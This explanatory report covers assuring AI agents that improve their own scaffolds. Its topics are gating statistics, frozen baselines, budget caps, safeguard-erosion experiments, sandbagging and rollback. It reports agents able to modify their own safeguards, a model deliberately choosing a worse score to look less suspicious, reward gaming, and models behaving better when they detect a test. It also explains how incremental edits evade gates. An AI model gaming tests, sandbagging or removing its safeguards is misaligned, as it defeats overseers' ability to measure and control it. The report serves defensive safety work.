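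*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows one person who ran a platform written by AI agents. Extra AI reviewers and monitors were useful, but the operator couldn't assume their reports were true. Testing changes on a copy of the platform worked well for behaviour the operator could see directly. The clearest failures involved backups, audits, gaps in monitoring and automatic recovery, which the operator could check only through evidence that software produced. One case can't show how common such failures are, but logs and permission checks are hard to observe for the same reason. A company should test them directly, for example by having the agent perform a known action and checking that it appears in the log.

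### What protection costs

Locking more of the scaffold rules out some improvements. Locking the evaluator and the release process probably sacrifices little, because an agent can get better at its work without changing either. The most useful edits in *Agentic Harness Engineering* were to memory and tools, which a developer could leave unlocked.

Restricting permissions can reduce the gains from scaffold changes much more. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain in Evo-Bench came from web search, and a search tool is useless without access to the web. A company could keep such gains by letting the agent request new access and having a person decide. This adds a delay, but new tools that need more access should be much rarer than ordinary edits.

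Protecting the logs from all changes can also keep the agent from improving them. Chen and colleagues studied about 57,780 development records from 30 popular open-source agents and found that observability (the logs and traces that record what an agent did) was one of the three most frequent sources of scaffold flaws. Poor logs also make it harder for the agent to learn from its failures. A developer could therefore let the agent add new records but not remove or change existing ones. A program could enforce this by checking that the new version of the scaffold still records everything the old one did.

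In AI research, the assigned task may be to change a protected part. A company might ask an agent to fix a faulty test, speed up the logging system, write a better monitor or improve the code that trains the next model. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards and might try to modify them. A company that forbids all work on protected parts loses much of the benefit of using AI in research, but if it grants an exception each time, the protection will soon have little effect.

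The best compromise is to let the agent work on a separate copy. For example, it can rewrite a monitor while the existing monitor continues to watch the agent, and people can decide later whether to adopt the new one. L3M similarly bars anyone who can write a change from authorising it. But if the company adopts the new monitor, it will rely on a program written by the model it needs to watch, so reviewers can first run both monitors on the same past records and examine every case that only the old one flagged.

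Training code is harder to check this way. The company can compare two monitors within hours, but it may have to train a new model to see the full effect of a change to the training code. Even then, it can only test how that model behaves.

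## How can the gain in capability be limited and detected?

Even if every edit is harmless alone, a series of edits can produce an agent much more capable than the one the company tested. The company can limit how long the improvement loop runs and what it may add, but these limits don't cap capability, so the company also has to measure the gain. The most useful comparison is with an earlier version of the agent that is kept unchanged (a frozen baseline), because the gain from each edit may be too small to notice.

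### What budgets can limit

| Cap | What it bounds | Why capability can still jump |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | How many changes the model can make before people look | One round is enough to add a search tool |
| Time | How long the model can work on its scaffold | Many copies can work at once |
| Computation | How many edits and test runs the loop can pay for | The best edit may be a cheap one |
| New tools | Which new resources the agent can use | Better instructions can make the old tools far more useful |
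| Steps per task | How long the finished agent can search for an answer | A better scaffold may need fewer steps |

Ideally, a company would cap the capability gain itself, measured in points, but it can enforce such a cap only by testing. The other caps limit the effort put into the loop, and the same effort can produce very different gains, as it did for the editors that Huang and colleagues compared. A gate that rejects edits that lower the score doesn't limit the total gain either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GLM-5 gained about 40 points entirely from edits that had passed such a gate.

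Caps are still useful because they limit how many changes can accumulate before a person intervenes. They should count all rounds since the last full safety test, across all loops. If a company allows 20 rounds per loop and runs five loops between tests, it has allowed 100 rounds. A cap on new tools also has to cover access to things like a command line, which an agent can use to write its own tools.

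### Freezing a version and releasing it in stages

A test result applies only to the version of the scaffold that was tested. The company should therefore freeze the scaffold before testing it and release the same files. If the agent edits its scaffold during or after the test, the company will be using a version that nobody tested.

The company can then release the frozen version in stages, first on copies of old jobs, then on a few low-risk jobs, and only later across the company. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview first inside the company and then to a small group of customers. That order protects the public but does little about risks from internal use, which begin at the first stage, so a self-edited scaffold needs several stages inside the company.

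A first stage without serious incidents is limited evidence of safety. If an agent completes 300 jobs without a serious incident, the company can be 95% confident only that the incident rate is below about 1%. At a rate just below that, the agent could still cause nearly 100 incidents in its next 10,000 jobs. These figures hold only if someone would notice an incident and later jobs resemble the first 300.

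### Ten small gains that add up to 20 points

Suppose a gate runs the old and new versions once each on *n* tasks, and stops the loop if the new version scores significantly higher. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for deciding whether a difference is significant. If both versions pass a fraction *p* of the tasks, and the runs are independent, the scores must differ by at least

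*d* = 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

to stand out from noise at the 95% level. With *p* = 0.5 and 160 tasks, *d* is about 11 percentage points. With 448 tasks, it is about 6.5 points. These are the sizes of the two task sets in Evo-Bench.

Suppose the model makes ten edits, and each raises the agent's true score by 2 points. On 160 tasks, an edit of that size has only about a 5% chance of triggering the alarm, compared with 2.5% for an edit that does nothing. All ten edits can therefore pass one by one, and the agent ends up 20 points better.

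A frozen baseline solves much of this problem, because the gate compares every new version with the version from before the first edit. The expected gain is 2 points after one edit, 4 after two, and so on. With 160 tasks, it first exceeds the noise at the sixth edit (12 points against 11), and with 448 tasks, at the fourth (8 against 6.5).

At those points, the gate has about a 57% chance of detecting the gain with 160 tasks and about a 67% chance with 448. The chance doesn't reach 80% until the eighth edit with 160 tasks or the fifth with 448. By then the agent would have gained 16 or 10 points, so a company with a small safety margin needs a more precise test.

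The baseline should be the last version that went through a full safety evaluation. If the company makes each accepted version the new baseline, it will again be trying to detect gains of 2 points at a time.

### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

Noise in a test score comes from luck in the attempts, since an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, and from the choice of tasks, since a different set might have been easier. Repeating each task reduces only the first kind of noise. A paired comparison reduces the second by giving both versions of the agent the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, so a task hard for both doesn't distort the difference between them.

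For a paired comparison with *K* attempts per task for each version, the formula becomes

*d* = 1.96 × √((ω² + 2σ²/*K*)/*n*).

Here σ² is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task, and ω² measures how much the effect of the edits varies from task to task. Suppose that the tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, and that the two versions mostly find the same tasks hard (a correlation of 0.9). Then σ² is 1/6 and ω² is 1/60, which gives these results:

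| Comparison | Difference needed, 160 tasks | Difference needed, 448 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, unpaired | 11.0 points | 6.5 points |
| Five runs each, unpaired | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| One run each, paired | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| Five runs each, paired | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Ten runs each, paired | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Pairing and repetition help most when used together. But even with ten paired runs on 448 tasks, or 4,480 attempts per version, a single edit that adds 2 points would fall just short of the required difference. The frozen baseline is therefore useful even for a company with a large testing budget.

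Real data show a similar pattern. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) analyzes a test of 164 programming problems with a pass rate of 50%. The test can distinguish two models only if their pass rates differ by at least 11 percentage points in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, or 2 to 4 in a paired one with repeated runs.

These calculations may still be too optimistic. Miller warns that related tasks are not independent, and found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the correct values would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. It also compares two samples from the same model, a check that would suit a gate. If a gate often reports a difference between two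 runs of an unchanged agent, its estimate of the noise is too low.

### Showing that a gain is small

Most research on gates addresses the opposite problem, adopting edits that only seem to help. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small models that edited their own prompts. When no large improvement was available, the usual rule of keeping any edit that raised the score adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them brought no gain on fresh tasks. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the same rule can hide losses, because an edit may raise the average while breaking tasks the agent could already do. On one benchmark of office questions, accepted edits broke 42.8% of the tasks that a DeepSeek model had been solving. The *SAGE* gate, which requires clearly more wins than losses on the same tasks, reduced this to zero.

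Both gates reject an edit unless the evidence shows a gain, which makes sense for performance. A safety gate should instead assume that capability has risen until the evidence shows that any rise is small. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because even if two single runs on 160 tasks give equal scores, the true gain could still be 10 points.

The company can set in advance the largest gain it will accept, and pass a new version only if the upper end of the range around its measured gain is below that limit. If the limit is 5 points, and five paired runs on 448 tasks give a range of 2.7 points either way, a version passes if its measured gain is below 2.3 points. With single unpaired runs on 160 tasks, the range is so much wider that a version would have to score 6 points worse than the baseline to pass. A weak test therefore delays the loop instead of letting it continue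 unchecked, which gives the company a reason to run a better one.

ZayxShawn's method could also reduce the work such tests require. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the new version solves a task that the old one fails, and halves it when the reverse happens. Once the stake reaches 20, which can happen after eight wins in a row, the new version is very probably better. A version that is no better has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however often someone checks. ZayxShawn uses this to decide which edits to adopt, but a company could use it as an alarm by comparing each version with the frozen baseline on fresh tasks and carrying the stake over from one version to the next. The alarm could then go off early after a large gain, but a few bad versions at the start would shrink the stake and could delay it.

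### Testing danger and oversight as well

The company needs to test dangerous capabilities directly, with tasks that play no part in choosing edits. The gate should not rely on the score that the loop is trying to raise, because an edit can greatly improve abilities that this score doesn't measure, as happened in Xu's experiment with difficult search questions.

Oversight needs its own tests, because a new version can still behave well after losing a safeguard. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents whose notes sometimes contained another user's login details. Four written rules guarded against misuse, for example by labelling each login with its owner, and two of these rules were each enough on their own. Deleting one of those two therefore caused almost no visible harm while the other remained.

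The researchers ran loops in which every round proposed deleting one of the rules, and compared several gates:

| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Deletions needed to cause harm, on average | Misuse when a weaker model used the final scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Higher score, plus 120 tests for harm | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Higher score, plus tests with each remaining rule removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
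| Statistically significant gain | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The tests for harm kept the agent safe under its own model but didn't stop it from losing its spare safeguards. Requiring a significant gain worked best here because deleting the rules had almost no real benefit. In a second environment, the safeguards used up steps that the agent needed for its work, so deleting them improved performance, and 7 of 12 loops with the same kind of gate lost protection.

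A larger test set can make this worse. At one level of cost, all six scaffolds stayed protected when loops tested each edit on 20 tasks, but none did when loops used 40, because the larger test was better at detecting the real benefit of removing a safeguard. More precise statistics on task performance therefore need to be paired with separate tests of oversight.

Because So and colleagues planted most of the deletions themselves, their results don't show how often a model would propose them. The safeguards were only instructions, and the large differences appeared with much weaker models. But the study's third gate is a good example for other kinds of oversight. A company could switch off one monitor in a test environment and see whether the others still catch a known bad action.

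### Would the model try its best at the gate?

Sandbagging means deliberately hiding an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that it could lead developers to underestimate a model and deploy it with too few safeguards. An improvement loop may give a model a reason to sandbag, because high scores on ordinary tasks get its edits accepted, while high scores on dangerous ones may stop the loop.

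A model might underperform without a hostile motive. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers that a model might do so because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because it wants to be deployed or monitored less.

Repeated runs don't help against sandbagging, because they only average out random variation. Comparing the new scaffold with the baseline helps in some cases. If the model always scores 10 points below its true ability, the difference between the two scores will still show the gain. If it aims for the same modest score every time, the difference will be zero however much the scaffold has improved.

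For its system card on Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, Anthropic had a model check 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests for refusals or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to sandbag without mentioning it in its visible reasoning, but thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubts that this will remain true of more capable models.

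Anthropic found that in a test of AI research ability, Claude Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly good scores and deliberately chose a worse one to look less suspicious. This was one transcript, and the model was apparently hiding an unfair advantage more than an ability, but it shows that a model can lower its score because of how the score will look. Anthropic remained "moderately confident" that sandbagging had not undermined its tests of covert abilities, though less confident than for earlier models.

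A model has to recognise a test before it can treat it differently, and newer models seem to do both more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an alignment audit, internal signs suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 32 to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that the card doesn't show how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell whether the tests made it look safer or less safe than it is.

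*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment measured agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative, and it concerns cheating in one artificial setting. But it suggests that good behaviour at an obvious gate may be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

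A company can look for sandbagging by comparing related results. If a new scaffold makes an agent much better at ordinary programming but no better at dangerous tasks that need the same skills, the company should find out why. It can also run the new scaffold with a model that it trusts more. If that model improves on the dangerous tasks and the untrusted one doesn't, that is another warning sign. Neither comparison would prove sandbagging, since honest models also gain different amounts from the same scaffold. Light fine-tuning on the dangerous tasks can draw out hidden ability. Anthropic had not done this for its tests of covert abilities, partly because simple versions of the training would give unrealistically high scores.

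### After a jump

When a version scores well above the baseline, the company should stop adopting edits and stop using the new version. It can then repeat the test, since the alarm may be false. If the company compares 20 versions with the baseline and none is really better, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 40%. The higher score may also come from leaked answers or a broken test.

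If the jump is real, the company should return the agent to the last version that passed a full safety test, because the version just before the alarm may already contain most of the gain. To find the cause, the company can test a version with half of the edits, then keep halving the set of edits that could be responsible. This takes at most four tests for ten edits if one edit caused the jump, but it won't work well if each edit contributed a little.

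Anthropic has done something similar with training. In February 2026, it saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, for example by addressing notes to a reviewer whom nobody had mentioned. The company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier copy of the model, and changed the training tasks so that the model would not relearn the habit. Changing the tasks matters in an improvement loop too, because if the same model restarts from the same scaffold with the same tasks and evaluator, it may well rediscover the edit.

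By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, a larger problem that took longer to fix. In April, it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired task to pass a new check. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. After the security incidents in July, it also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, then resumed most of them. After a pause, a company could likewise resume ordinary scaffold edits before it allows new tools again.

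### What returning to an old version leaves behind

Anthropic could undo three days of training because a saved copy of a model contains all of its weights. But a scaffold edit may have effects in many places, and restoring the old scaffold reverses only some of them.

If the agent saved what it had learned in memory files, then after the company restores an earlier scaffold, the agent may read those files and behave much as it did with the new one. The company therefore has to restore the agent's memory from the same date as the scaffold.

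A useful tool may already be part of the company's shared code, where other agents use it. Removing it could break their work.

**Training data.** A later model trained on records of the improved agent's work may learn the same methods and apply them under any scaffold. The company can remove those records if it labelled them with the scaffold version that produced them, but this only works before training.

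**Other models and tasks.** Someone may have copied the scaffold to use with other models or on other tasks, and it may work well there. In *Evo²* (2026), a scaffold improved on a different programming benchmark scored 43.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 48.3% for a scaffold improved on SWE-bench itself. A copy that has lost safeguards can be worse than the original, because a weaker model may need rules that the original model could do without.

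The frozen baseline also helps check the rollback. The company can compare the restored agent with a clean copy of the same version. If the restored agent scores higher, it is probably still using something from the later versions. The comparison can't show what has gone into training data or other teams' agents. To trace that, the company needs records of where each version was used.

### Testing on a schedule or after a change

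Testing on a fixed schedule is easy to plan and makes costs predictable, but it is too slow for an improvement loop. Testing after every change avoids the delay but costs much more.

Suppose a loop produces 20 versions of the scaffold. A long test that runs each version five times on 448 tasks would take 44,800 attempts. A short test that runs each version once on 160 tasks would take only 3,200, but would miss most small gains. The company could use the short test for every version and the long test for every fifth, for a total of 12,160 attempts, about a quarter as many as giving every version the long test.

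These figures leave out tests that need experts, which are often the slowest. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7 and skipped some manual tests because it had already assessed the stronger Mythos model. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi accepts this reasoning but thinks the company should keep up the habit of testing. The same reasoning wouldn't justify skipping tests in an improvement loop, because each new version may be the strongest so far. But if a company finds it hard to repeat every manual test after six weeks, it won't repeat them every few hours. It will have to pause the loop for expert tests or accept that they lag behind the latest version.

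A company should decide in advance which changes require the full set of tests. Suitable triggers include new access, any edit to code that affects oversight, a measured gain that uses up a set fraction of the safety margin, and a set number of edits. The company should add up all gains and edits since the last full test, because otherwise many small changes could each stay below the trigger.

The company should also test the agent regularly, because the agent can become more capable without an edit that triggers a test. The websites and software it uses may improve, its memory may grow, or staff may give it new kinds of work.
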